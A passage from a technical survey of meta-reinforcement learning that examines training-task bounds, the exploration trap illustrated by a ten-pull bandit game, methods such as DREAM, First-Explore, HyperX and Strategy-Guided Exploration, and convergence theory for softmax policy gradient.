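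Ghosh and colleagues ran their tests on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates game levels automatically. They trained each agent on 200 levels and scored it on the full range of levels. They compared LEEP, with four policies, with the standard algorithm PPO. They also tested PPO with a recurrent network that summarised the episode so far. The average returns after 25 million steps were as follows.

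| Game | PPO | PPO with recurrent summary | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

LEEP had a clear lead in Maze and Heist. In Dodgeball the lead appeared only with longer training, and in BigFish the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. With only 50 maze levels to train on, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's did not.

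Adding memory alone did not reliably improve performance. The recurrent network could identify the training level with over 99 per cent accuracy, so there was almost no uncertainty about the task during training and the policy had no incentive to learn to act under uncertainty.

These 2021 scores come from small networks, so they don't show how much current agents lose. Hoppmann and Scholz, writing in May 2026, report that large general-purpose models increasingly show adaptive behaviour that previously required purpose-built training. They add that, without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to judge how much of this is genuine meta-learning. A high score on a new test doesn't by itself show whether a large model learned during the test or had already trained on very similar tasks.

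### How many tasks are enough

A theoretical guarantee has to limit the Bayes gap using only the number of training tasks N and some facts about the problem. In *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) assume that the learner can play each of N sampled tasks as often as it likes and finds the best policy for them. Their first bound covers problems with finitely many states, actions and rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

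Bayes gap ≤ √(2 · log(2H/δ) · C² · T² / N)

where T is the number of steps, C is the largest possible reward per step and H is the number of deterministic policies that use the history. H is enormous, because a policy can respond differently to every history, and its logarithm grows exponentially with T. For the ten-pull game, the formula needs about 8 billion tasks to guarantee a gap below one point.

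Tamar and colleagues also prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in some problems. In their example, each task has its own binary number with T digits, and the agent usually sees one digit per step. At the last step it must choose an action, and the right choice depends on the number. If all the numbers are equally likely, a training set of 2ᵀ tasks misses about 37 per cent of them. With 20 digits, that leaves over 380,000 numbers for which the agent never saw the right action in training.

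Better guarantees need further assumptions. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) proposes estimating the task distribution and then finding the best policy for the estimate. If Δ is the total difference between the true and estimated probabilities, switching from one distribution to the other changes any policy's expected reward by at most C · T · Δ. This applies both to the policy that is best for the estimate and to the Bayes-optimal policy, so their expected rewards under the true distribution differ by at most 2 · C · T · Δ. The remaining problem is to estimate the distribution accurately.

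| Guarantee | What it assumes | How the bound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues, plain training | Finitely many states, actions and rewards | Falls as 1/√N, grows exponentially with T |
| Tamar and colleagues, with a penalty | No outcome is more than q times as likely in one task as in another | Falls as 1/N^(1/4), can grow as qᵀ |
| Tamar and colleagues, with a penalty | Finitely many tasks, the rarest with probability P | Falls as 1/N^(1/3), grows as T^(3/2) and as 1/√P |
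| Rimon and colleagues, smooth distribution | d numbers describe each task, and similar tasks are about equally likely | Falls roughly as 1/N^(1/(2+d)), grows in proportion to T |
| Rimon and colleagues, finite distribution | K possible tasks | Falls roughly as √(K/N), grows in proportion to T |

The penalty in the second and third rows favours giving all actions similar probabilities. It makes the learned policy less sensitive to any single training task, but the policy does somewhat worse on the original objective. Tamar and colleagues' bound includes a term for this loss.

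The second row gives no guarantee for the ten-pull game. A payout of 1 from the untested arm is possible in one task and impossible in the other, so q is infinite. Rimon and colleagues object to assuming that q is finite, since this requires every outcome to be possible in every task. Adding a little noise to each step makes q finite, but qᵀ can then be enormous.

For the same game, the bound in the last row requires far fewer tasks, about 5,000 for a gap below one point with 95 per cent confidence. Direct calculation showed that ten are enough, so even this bound is very conservative. It does capture how labels increase the number of tasks needed. If each game had one of 1,000 labels, there would be 2,000 possible tasks, and the bound would require about 1.6 million samples.

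For a smooth distribution, the dimension d matters most. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the error takes 8 times as many tasks when one number describes each task, and 4,096 times as many when ten numbers do. The unknown 25-square grid mentioned earlier takes 2,500 numbers to describe, which makes the bound useless. Rimon and colleagues therefore prove another version of the bound for tasks that vary mainly along a few directions. How quickly the required number of tasks grows then depends on the number of those directions, though the bound also includes the error made in finding them.

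All these guarantees assume that training finds the best policy for its sample or estimate. They also concern learning the task distribution, which matters less when an agent spends a long time in each task. Tamar and colleagues point out that some general exploration methods have limited regret in any task. In a game with 1,000 pulls, an agent that always tests the arm once and then keeps pulling the better arm loses at most half a point compared with the informed optimum, whatever the task distribution.

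### Evidence from more and more varied tasks

In a simple problem, a few dozen training tasks can be enough. Rimon and colleagues trained variBAD, the method with a separately trained belief, to find a goal hidden on a half-circle. The Bayes-optimal policy searches along the curve until it finds the goal, and goes straight there afterwards. An agent trained on only ten goals can score as well as this policy in training by checking those ten places.

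Rimon and colleagues tested each agent on 50 new goals. VariBAD was nearly optimal after training on 40 goals but failed after training on ten. With 20 or 30 training goals, agents earned more reward when the researchers added invented tasks, generated by smoothing over the task descriptions that variBAD had learned. The improvement was modest, and it disappeared with 40 real goals. A single number describes each task in this problem, so we can't assume that 40 goals would be enough for more complex tasks.

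DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent (AdA) on a much more varied set of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares the agent with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks it had not trained on. Both improved with repeated attempts at a task, and on most tasks the agent's score rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few attempts.

The agent had therefore learned something more general than the answers to its training tasks. But the comparison uses only the score from the last attempt, so an agent can explore wastefully in earlier attempts without lowering that score. The definition of Bayes-optimal behaviour used here also includes the rewards from those earlier attempts. The human players aren't a Bayes-optimal benchmark either.

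The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from the number of training tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz list other techniques that contributed to AdA's abilities, including distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an earlier one, and an automated curriculum, which chooses suitable tasks during training.

### When a simulator can generate tasks without limit

A simulator can, however, keep generating new tasks. If every training game had a new label, memorising labels would not help, and the agent would have to learn to test the arm. Rimon and colleagues note that most meta-RL research draws new tasks throughout training. With a representative simulator, the finite-task loss then shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

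This works only if the generator covers the task distribution. A program could produce a million kitchens by combining 12 floor plans with different wallpapers. A robot could memorise where the pots are in each floor plan and still fail to find them in a thirteenth. If real kitchens have other floor plans, the generator isn't representative, and more training in it would not help.

A generator that covers every task can still take a long time to produce the rare ones. Suppose that in one ten-pull game out of 1,000, the first pull of the untested arm loses 10,000 points. Testing then averages about −3.9 points per game, so the Bayes-optimal policy avoids the arm and earns 5.0. A sample of 1,000 games has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such game, and the best policy for that sample tests the arm, averaging about 8.9 points per game less than the Bayes-optimal policy. A sample of a million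 games would almost certainly include some with the penalty. If the penalty were only 10 points, missing those games would hardly matter, because testing would still be the best policy.

Inventing tasks from a small sample does not replace a generator with good coverage. In the half-circle problem, Rimon and colleagues also tried creating tasks by averaging the descriptions of known ones. This worked less well than smoothing, possibly because the average of two points on the half-circle lies inside the curve, where there are never any goals.

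Many training sets have no generator that can produce more tasks. Rimon and colleagues give the examples of an agent that learns only from tasks it has already encountered in deployment and an agent trained on data collected in advance. Sets of mathematics problems for language models are often fixed too, and a model that sees the same problems repeatedly can raise its score by memorising the answers.

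## Failing to discover useful exploration during training

If a simulator keeps producing new tasks, the algorithm maximises expected reward, and the network can represent the Bayes-optimal policy, then any remaining gap from Bayes-optimal performance arises because training failed to find that policy. One common cause is that the agent never discovers during training that exploration increases reward.

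### Exploring a task and exploring policies

In the ten-pull game, the Bayes-optimal policy explores by testing the unknown arm. Training must also explore, by trying policies that test the arm and policies that don't, to find out which earn more. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use "task-exploration" for the agent's exploration within a task and "meta-exploration" for exploration across policies during training.

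Reward lost during meta-exploration in a simulator doesn't matter, even over a million games, because only the finished policy's reward counts. But most algorithms try new policies only by making individual actions somewhat random, and a good exploration strategy has several parts that are useful only together. The agent has to run a test, remember the result and act on it. Adding one part without the others can lower the reward even when adding all of them would raise it.

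Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a treasure hidden somewhere on a circle of tall grass. The agent has 100 steps to find it. It can walk around the circle, or climb a mountain in the middle, see where the treasure is and go straight there. Climbing is the better plan, but each step on the mountain carries an extra penalty, and seeing the treasure doesn't help until the agent has learned to use its location. VariBAD and RL², the two designs that came close to optimal search on the 25-square grid, learned to walk around the circle instead of climbing.

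### The trap in the ten-pull game

We can calculate when testing is worthwhile for an agent that is still learning. After testing an arm, the agent chooses it on each later pull with probability c if the test's payout was 1, and with probability d if it was 0. An ideal agent has c = 1 and d = 0.

- If the arm pays (chance 0.3), the agent gets 1 from the test. Each of the nine later pulls gives 1 with probability c and 0.5 otherwise, so the total is 1 + 9 · (0.5 + 0.5c) = 5.5 + 4.5c.
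- If the arm is a dud (chance 0.7), the agent gets 0 from the test. Each later pull gives 0 with probability d and 0.5 otherwise, so the total is 4.5 − 4.5d.

Weighted by their chances, these come to

value of testing first = 4.8 + 1.35c − 3.15d

An agent that starts with the safe arm and stays with it gets 5.0.

| Agent's response to the test | c | d | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.90 |
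| Always keeps a paying arm, drops a dud half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 4.58 |
| Right three times in four | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5.03 |
| Always drops a dud, keeps a paying arm half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 5.48 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 6.15 |

An untrained agent chooses at random, so it earns 1.1 points less by starting with a test than it would by always playing the safe arm. It will not stay with the safe arm, but even if it starts there and continues at random, it averages 4.1 points, compared with 3.9 when it starts with a test. Training therefore makes the test rarer, although a competent agent would gain 1.15 points from it.

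Rarer tests also slow down the learning that would make testing worthwhile. If a is the chance that the agent tests first, its expected total is

J = 5 + a · (1.35c − 3.15d − 0.2)

A small increase in c raises J by 1.35a times the increase, and a small decrease in d raises it by 3.15a times the decrease. Both effects shrink to zero as a approaches zero, because an agent that never tests gets no practice in responding to a result. If a reaches zero while the responses are still poor, no small change to a, c or d raises the expected total. The policy that always plays safe, which has a search loss of 1.15, is then a local optimum, meaning that it does at least as well as every nearby policy.

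Whether training ends there depends on which the agent learns faster, whether to test or how to respond. Suppose a separate weight controls each of the three chances through a logistic curve, all three start at one half, and training follows the exact slope of J. The chance of testing falls to about 0.37, then climbs back towards 1 once the agent responds well enough for testing to be worthwhile. But whether to test is easier to learn than how to respond, which requires memory. If the weight for testing changes ten times as fast as the others, the chance of testing falls to about one in 3,800 before it starts to rise. The agent then has hardly any games from which to learn how to respond, and a real training run may end long before the chance recovers.

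### Learning exploration and its use separately

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes learning to explore and learning to use what exploration finds as a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot chef benefits from finding the ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them. If an agent gathers the right information early in training but uses it badly, it receives low reward and learns to stop gathering that information.

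In one setting researchers have studied, each task begins with an exploration episode whose reward doesn't count. The agent loses no reward by exploring, but it gains nothing either until it can use what it finds.

The proof of how slow this can be uses a simple problem. Each episode lasts H steps, with A possible actions at each step. One sequence of H actions in the exploration episode reveals which of M tasks the agent faces. Each task has its own winning sequence, which earns 1 in the later episode, while every other sequence earns 0. The proof sets M to A^H, the number of possible sequences, so each sequence wins in one task.

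RL² judges the revealing sequence by the reward that follows. To see its value, it has to play the revealing sequence and then the winning sequence for that task, which random play does about once in A^(2H) attempts, and it needs to do this for every task. The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose, called DREAM, only has to notice that the sequence reveals the task. To learn the best exploration from random play, the expected numbers of samples are

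- for RL², at least of the order of A^(2H) · M · log(A^H);
- for DREAM, at most of the order of A^H · log(A^H).

The ratio between them is A^H · M, which grows exponentially with episode length. With eight actions, it is 64 for one-step episodes and about 262,000 for three-step episodes.

The saving on the whole problem is smaller, because this count leaves out learning the winning sequences. Finding those at random takes on the order of A^H · M · log M samples, even when the agent knows its task. Including these samples lowers the ratio for three steps to about 512. The count also continues until no later bad luck could reverse the ranking of the sequences, but a learner may explore effectively before then.

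DREAM avoids the trap by giving each training task an ID number. One policy receives a code computed from the ID and learns to collect reward, so it can practise cooking in kitchen 17 without searching that kitchen first. A penalty removes information from the code that doesn't help earn reward, such as wall colour. A separate exploration policy earns a reward for each observation that makes the code easier to predict. After training there is no ID, so a decoder predicts the code from the exploration episode and passes it to the policy that collects reward.

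In the ten-pull game, the code would only need to record whether the arm pays. With an accurate decoder, the exploration policy would earn an average reward of −0.3 · log 0.3 − 0.7 · log 0.7, or about 0.61, for a test and nothing for a safe pull. These rewards don't depend on c or d, so poor use of the result no longer discourages testing.

Liu and colleagues report that DREAM achieved returns 90 per cent higher than existing methods. They compared it with variBAD, with IMPORT (which also uses task IDs) and with E-RL², a version of RL² that ignores reward from the exploration episode. For a fourth method, PEARL, they calculated the best return that posterior sampling could reach. They ran each trained method three times.

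In one problem, four coloured buses lead to four corners of a grid, and the destinations differ between tasks. DREAM learned to ride three buses in the exploration episode and work out where the fourth goes. E-RL² and IMPORT did no better than an agent that doesn't explore, and variBAD reached that same level more slowly. In another problem, set in a 3D scene, a sign gives the colour of the object to collect, and the agent loses a point for taking the wrong one. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The methods trained end to end avoided all the objects and scored close to zero.

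Liu and colleagues designed these problems to require exploration that looks different from collecting reward. They note that on common benchmarks, an agent can explore optimally just by trying each rewarded behaviour in turn. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows how much the method can gain where the trap is severe, and typical gains may be much smaller.

DREAM also depends on seeing the same training tasks repeatedly, with IDs that let it recognise them. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, object that this rules out training in which every environment is new. A constant supply of new tasks is the best protection against memorising the training set, so a designer may have to choose between DREAM's benefits and this protection. However, the IDs don't have to be perfect, since DREAM did equally well on one problem when each task had three different IDs.

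Because the exploration episode is free, DREAM's exploration policy may also test too much for a game in which every reward counts.

### When exploring costs reward

Norman and Clune argue that methods trained on total reward fail to learn to explore when the best policy must give up immediate reward to explore and exploring raises total reward only if the agent then uses the results reliably. The ten-pull game meets both conditions. An agent gives up 0.2 points on average with each test, and if it is equally likely to respond correctly to success and to failure, it has to be right about 74 per cent of the time before testing raises its average total reward.

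Norman and Clune's simplest experiment is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm always gives a fixed reward. The mean rewards of the other nine are drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, and individual rewards vary around those means. They trained RL² and their own method, First-Explore, on two versions of this bandit. They also ran posterior sampling and UCB, a standard rule that picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward.

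| Method | Average total, fixed arm pays 0.5 | Average total, fixed arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Posterior sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

Raising the fixed payout from 0 to 0.5 can't lower the best achievable total, because an agent could play as before and keep any extra reward. Yet the change cut RL²'s total by more than half. Four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the fixed arm and earned exactly 50. This is strong evidence for the trap because both versions used the same network and number of arms, although Norman and Clune tuned the training settings separately for each.

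First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. It trains the exploit policy to maximise reward in a single episode, given the record of earlier exploration. It reinforces the explore policy's episodes if the exploit policy then does better than it had before, regardless of the reward earned while exploring. After training, the designers try different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the number with the highest average total reward. In the ten-pull game, with each pull as an episode, one exploratory pull followed by nine exploiting pulls would give the Bayes-optimal 6.15.

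Norman and Clune also used a grid of 81 squares with eight hidden objects, each worth between −4 and 2 points. Stepping on an unknown object loses a point on average, and one object in three is worth revisiting. Trying an unknown object therefore gains points on average only if an agent that finds a good one returns to it more than three times. Over ten episodes, First-Explore averaged 2.0 points, RL² and variBAD 0.2 each, and HyperX, a method with exploration bonuses, −0.2. When objects were worth between 0 and 2 points, so that exploring no longer lost points, First-Explore averaged 11.1 and the other three methods between 7.2 and 9.6.

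In randomly generated mazes with rewards and traps that look alike, First-Explore averaged 0.47, while a perfect player could average at most 0.64. RL² and variBAD learned to turn on the spot and scored exactly 0 in every run.

First-Explore also led in games without the trap, so it had advantages besides escaping it. It used a different network and training method from the others, so comparing it with them overstates the effect of separating the two policies. The drop in each older method's performance when exploring meant giving up reward is better evidence.

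Norman and Clune say that the older methods keep performing poorly however long they train. They plot this for the grid of hidden objects, where RL² and variBAD soon learned to stand still and training HyperX for ten times as long made no difference. They do not prove that recovery is impossible, and one of their five RL² runs on the bandit partly escaped. Exact updates also eventually recover in the ten-pull calculation. Even so, extending training by any practical amount may not help.

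First-Explore doesn't need task IDs, but it assumes that a fixed period of exploration followed by exploitation is good enough. Suppose the ten-pull game had two untested arms, each with its own 0.3 chance of paying. The best policy tests the second arm only if the first doesn't pay, and averages 6.85. Always testing both first averages 6.64, and always testing only one averages 6.15.

Training the explore policy also ignores the reward lost during a test, so the policy may choose a test that loses a lot of reward when another would reveal as much and lose less. Training rewards each exploration episode only for improving the next exploit episode, and ignores the episode's effect on later exploration. Norman and Clune give the example of mapping a plain over four days from a camp in the centre. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as exploring one quarter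 of the plain, but the explorer must then cross old ground on the other three days.

### When there is hardly any reward to learn from

Training can also fail because the agent gets no useful signal. An agent that picks among four actions at random makes ten particular choices in a row about once in a million attempts. If only that sequence earns a reward, the agent may never get one to learn from.

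Zintgraf and colleagues built HyperX for such problems by adding two bonuses to variBAD. One rewards the agent for reaching hyperstates (combinations of state and belief) that it has rarely met. To compute this bonus, HyperX trains one network to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights. The copying error can serve as the bonus because it is small for familiar hyperstates and large for new ones.

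This bonus means little early in training, when variBAD's belief model is still inaccurate. The other bonus rewards the agent for visiting places where the model predicts rewards or movements badly. Visiting them provides the data needed to improve the model. Both bonuses shrink during training so that the final policy is optimised only for the real reward.

In one test, a simulated robot must run either forwards or backwards but isn't told which. It earns a reward for speed in the right direction only after moving well away from its starting point. The best plan is to run far enough one way to find out, then turn round if necessary.

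| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| VariBAD | −1.1 |
| RL² | −0.7 |
| Exact belief supplied, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Exact belief supplied, bonus for new positions | 639 |
| Exact belief supplied, bonus for new hyperstates | 824 |
| HyperX | 820 |

The agent in the third row failed even though Zintgraf and colleagues gave it the correct belief at every step. It did not have to learn how to interpret its observations, so the failure was in exploration. A bonus for new positions helped, but agents trained with it went back to the unrewarded zone and stayed there if their first direction was wrong. The starting area was already familiar, but being there while believing that the reward was on the other side was new, so the hyperstate bonus encouraged the agent to keep going.

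HyperX also learned to climb the mountain in all ten runs of the treasure problem. With only the hyperstate bonus, the agent learned only to walk around the circle. With only the prediction-error bonus, it learned to climb in about 70 per cent of runs.

HyperX doesn't need task IDs, but it does need an explicit belief model, a sensible measure of novelty, and bonuses of the right size that fade at the right time. In the ten-pull game, a bonus for testing must exceed 1.1 points to attract an untrained agent that would otherwise play safe, and it must last until 1.35c − 3.15d is above 0.2. If it fades sooner, the ordinary reward discourages testing again, which is how Norman and Clune explain HyperX's failure in their grid. If it never fades, it can keep the agent testing where testing loses reward. When only one arm in 20 pays, for example, testing loses 0.225 points on average, so any permanent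 bonus larger than that would keep the agent testing.

This failure occurs when random variation in a policy's actions produces the rewarding behaviour too rarely to reinforce it. Sparse rewards don't always cause it. For example, VariBAD solved two standard sparse-reward benchmarks without any bonuses.

### Whether fine-tuning finds new solutions

Unlike a network with random weights, a language model starts reward-based fine-tuning having read many descriptions of how to test something and respond to the result. In the ten-pull game, a model that already responded well to test results would benefit from its first few tests, so training would reinforce them. But if a model hardly ever tries the right approach, training has almost nothing to reinforce, because the model's own choices help determine the data it learns from.

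This has led to a dispute about whether fine-tuning with rewards finds solutions that the original model, called the base model, could not have produced. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a set of problems is the average over them.

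Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 15.5 per cent and its pass@1,000 is almost 100 per cent. If training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 99 per cent and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 49.5 per cent, but pass@1,000 falls to 50 per cent because the model can no longer solve the harder problem.

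*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) cites Yue and colleagues (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning on reasoning problems mainly increases the likelihood of solutions the model can already produce and has difficulty finding new ones. This is plausible because GRPO gets no signal from a problem until the model happens to solve it.

Szot and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to act over several steps in coding, phone control, household tasks and software tool use. Their base model solved 69 per cent of the coding problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best existing training method brought the single-attempt success rate to 64 per cent, just short of that ceiling.

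Szot and colleagues' method, Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), reached 73 per cent. On the household tasks, too, the trained model succeeded more often in a single attempt than the base model did with all its allowed attempts. They conclude that better exploration during training can produce abilities the base model didn't have.

The result is evidence that the base model's pass@k isn't a strict limit on what training can achieve, but a failure in 2,048 attempts doesn't mean that the base model could never succeed. If its chance of solving a problem is one in 10,000 per attempt, it will fail all 2,048 attempts about 81 per cent of the time. A training run that makes 8,000 attempts at the same problem has a 55 per cent chance of producing at least one success. So a trained model can exceed the base model's measured pass@k by reinforcing a very rare solution that the base model could already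 produce.

The ceiling also depends on how researchers sample from the base model. Szot and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings raised the base model's pass@16 in coding without any training. SGE's training attempts sometimes included an earlier failed plan and the error messages from its program, while the base model's attempts were independent of each other. Some of SGE's advantage may therefore come from this extra feedback.

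A solution that a policy finds once in 10,000 attempts is almost useless in practice, so making it reliable is a real gain. But if ordinary fine-tuning rarely samples the approach that a Bayes-optimal agent would take, the policy's average score can rise while staying far below that agent's.

### Newer methods for language-model agents

SGE searches over plans instead of individual actions. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy. During training, SGE samples the strategy at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, and then samples the action at a lower temperature. It also shows the model some of its earlier strategies for the same task and prompts it to improve on the failures or find variations on the successes.

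In one phone-control task, an agent had to save a note as a text file, which required opening a menu to change the file extension. In 16 ordinary samples, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name, with the same useless effect each time. When it first wrote out different strategies, its taps covered several parts of the dialogue box, including the menu.

The benefit carried over to tasks outside the training set, measured by the percentage that the model solved in a single attempt.

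| Environment | Base model | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone control | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household tasks | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Software tools | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The GRPO models also wrote a strategy before acting, so the difference comes from how SGE varies and revises those strategies. Memorised answers to the training problems can't explain the improvement on unseen tasks. But SGE requires a base model that can already generate sensible alternative strategies. With a model of 600 million parameters, scores on hard coding problems stayed close to zero under both SGE and GRPO. These experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much the largest current models would gain.

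SGE improves exploration during training but doesn't directly reward an agent for gathering information when it meets a new task. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) try to teach that behaviour in *Learning to Explore*. They first show that instructing trained agents to try alternatives is not enough. Across four training methods and three model sizes, this exploration lowered the score on a phone-control benchmark in eight of 12 cases.

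The EAPO method has the agent keep written notes on what it has seen and what it still needs to know. A separate model estimates how useful those notes are for completing the task. The exploration reward compares the value of acting on the current notes with their value after adding the newly observed screen. It discounts the second value by two steps, because the agent needs one step to look and another to use what it finds. An agent that already knows enough therefore gains little by looking further.

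Hua and colleagues report improvements of 20 to 60 per cent over existing methods in four environments, with a training overhead of about 30 per cent. The reward depends on a learned estimate of which information leads to success. If successful attempts are too rare to train that estimate, the agent still has no reliable way to learn which information is worth gathering. The reward for information also reflects its estimated contribution to success, which may differ from its value to a Bayes-optimal agent, so an agent with better task scores may still explore too much or too little.

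## Slow and biased learning from the data collected

An agent can try the right behaviour during training, earn more reward from it, and still end up with a poor policy. The updates may be too small, or random events later in the game may hide the benefit. The network may also misjudge future reward, or respond less and less to new data. All of these add to the search loss.

### Why rare actions improve slowly

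To leave out the exploration trap, suppose an agent in the ten-pull game already responds correctly to a test. Testing first is then worth 6.15 and playing safe is worth 5.0, and the agent only has to learn which to choose. It tests with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a weight in the network. This is the two-option case of the softmax function, which most policy networks use to turn scores into probabilities. The expected total is J = 5 + 1.15q, and the slope of q with respect to θ is q(1 − q), so

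dJ/dθ = q(1 − q) · 1.15

The advantage of testing is 1.15 points in both cases, but the slope is 0.2875 at q = 0.5 and only 0.0114 at q = 0.01, because changing the weight of a very unlikely action hardly changes its probability.

If each update changes θ by 0.1 times the exact slope, going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.5 takes about 940 updates. Starting from q = 0.001 takes about 8,800. Progress slows again as q approaches 1, but this does little harm, because at q = 0.99 the agent loses only 0.01 points per game.

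A real training run has to estimate the slope from games. At q = 0.01, a batch of 64 games has a 53 per cent chance of containing no test. Larger batches make this less likely, but neither larger batches nor a larger network makes the average slope steeper. More training solves the problem in this example. Optimisers that rescale small gradients can speed up learning, though they also magnify the noise.

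With more than two actions, the probability of choosing the best one can fall before it rises. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three arms that pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts by pulling the worst arm 94 per cent of the time. If it initially pulls the best arm 5 per cent of the time and the second-best 1 per cent, it is close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, it takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best arm.

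The slope for each arm's weight is the arm's probability times its advantage over the policy's average reward. At the bad start, the average is 0.149, so the slope is 0.05 · 0.751 = 0.038 for the second-best arm and 0.01 · 0.851 = 0.009 for the best. The second-best arm's weight therefore grows more than four times as fast. Soon the agent pulls that arm almost every time, and the slope for the best arm is nearly zero.

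In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) change the update to reduce this delay. Their method gives more weight to unlikely actions that turn out better than average and less to those that turn out worse. It left the same bad start much faster than the ordinary update. They also construct a case where several situations share weights and the method settles on a policy that isn't the best. But the method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary update when they used it to train a neural network to label handwritten digits.

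### What the convergence theorems promise

In principle, softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* for exact gradients in the tabular case, where every action in every state has its own weight. Mei and colleagues then showed that the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. For a bandit with K arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and equal starting probabilities, the loss is at most 5K²/t. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 after 2,000 updates with two arms and after 500 million with 1,000 arms.

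The theorem for problems with many states also requires training to start in every state with nonzero probability. For an agent facing an unknown task, each history is a separate state. Ordinary training starts every game with an empty history, so it doesn't meet this condition. A designer could start some simulated games halfway through, with a test result already in the agent's memory. But a table also needs a weight for every history, which is impractical even for a bandit with 20 pulls.

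Even when the conditions hold, convergence can be too slow to be useful. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state. Training starts with equal probabilities and uses exact gradients, yet bringing the average loss down to 0.07 takes at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates, where |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter.

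The important states form a chain, and the best action in one state depends on what the agent will do in the states that follow. Until the agent has learned to act well in those later states, updates make the best action less likely, and its probability then has to recover from a very low value. Li and colleagues show that the number of updates needed for each state is at least on the order of the number needed for the state learned two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, 1,000 updates would grow to about 32,000 after two more states, 5.6 million after four and 13 billion after six.

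This is a worst case built to be slow, and the natural policy gradient can avoid it by correcting for the flatness of the softmax function. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, this method comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states.

Sampling noise can reverse that advantage. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) show that ordinary softmax policy gradient still converges when it estimates gradients from its own actions, while the natural gradient has a positive chance of settling permanently on a wrong action. They also prove that any algorithm that converges faster than 1/t must sometimes fail if it has no outside information about which action is best.

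We can calculate this chance for a simplified ten-pull game in which testing always earns 6.15 and playing safe always earns 5.0. After each game, the sampled natural gradient increases the weight of the action the agent took by the learning rate times the reward, divided by that action's probability. With a learning rate of 0.2 and even odds at the start, choosing the safe option once raises its probability from 50 to 88 per cent, and choosing it again raises it to 96 per cent. The chance that the agent never tests, however long training continues, is about 41 per cent. Subtracting the policy's true average reward from each game's total would prevent the failure here, because the safe option would then count as worse than average.

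Ordinary softmax updates are less likely to make a policy settle on one action too early, because they shrink as that action's probability approaches 1. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in a bandit they converge to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided no two arms have the same average reward. However, this result assumes unlimited training. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) points out that over a finite run, a policy that almost always picks the same action rarely produces the samples that would correct it. One remedy is to collect data with a separate policy that tries every action often enough.

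### When actions share weights

A neural network uses the same weights for many actions and situations, so the tabular theorems do not apply. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows how sharing weights can leave training stuck even with exact gradients. Its example is a bandit with four actions, with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6. The policy has only two weights, and it computes each action's score from two fixed numbers describing that action.

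Some setting of these two weights chooses the best action almost every time. From one starting point, though, softmax policy gradient ends at the action with a reward of 8. To move from there to the action with a reward of 9, the weights must pass through settings where the policy earns less, and gradient ascent doesn't make changes that lower the expected reward. Swapping the descriptions of the second and third actions removes this obstacle. The natural gradient succeeds in both versions but fails in a third version, where softmax policy gradient succeeds.

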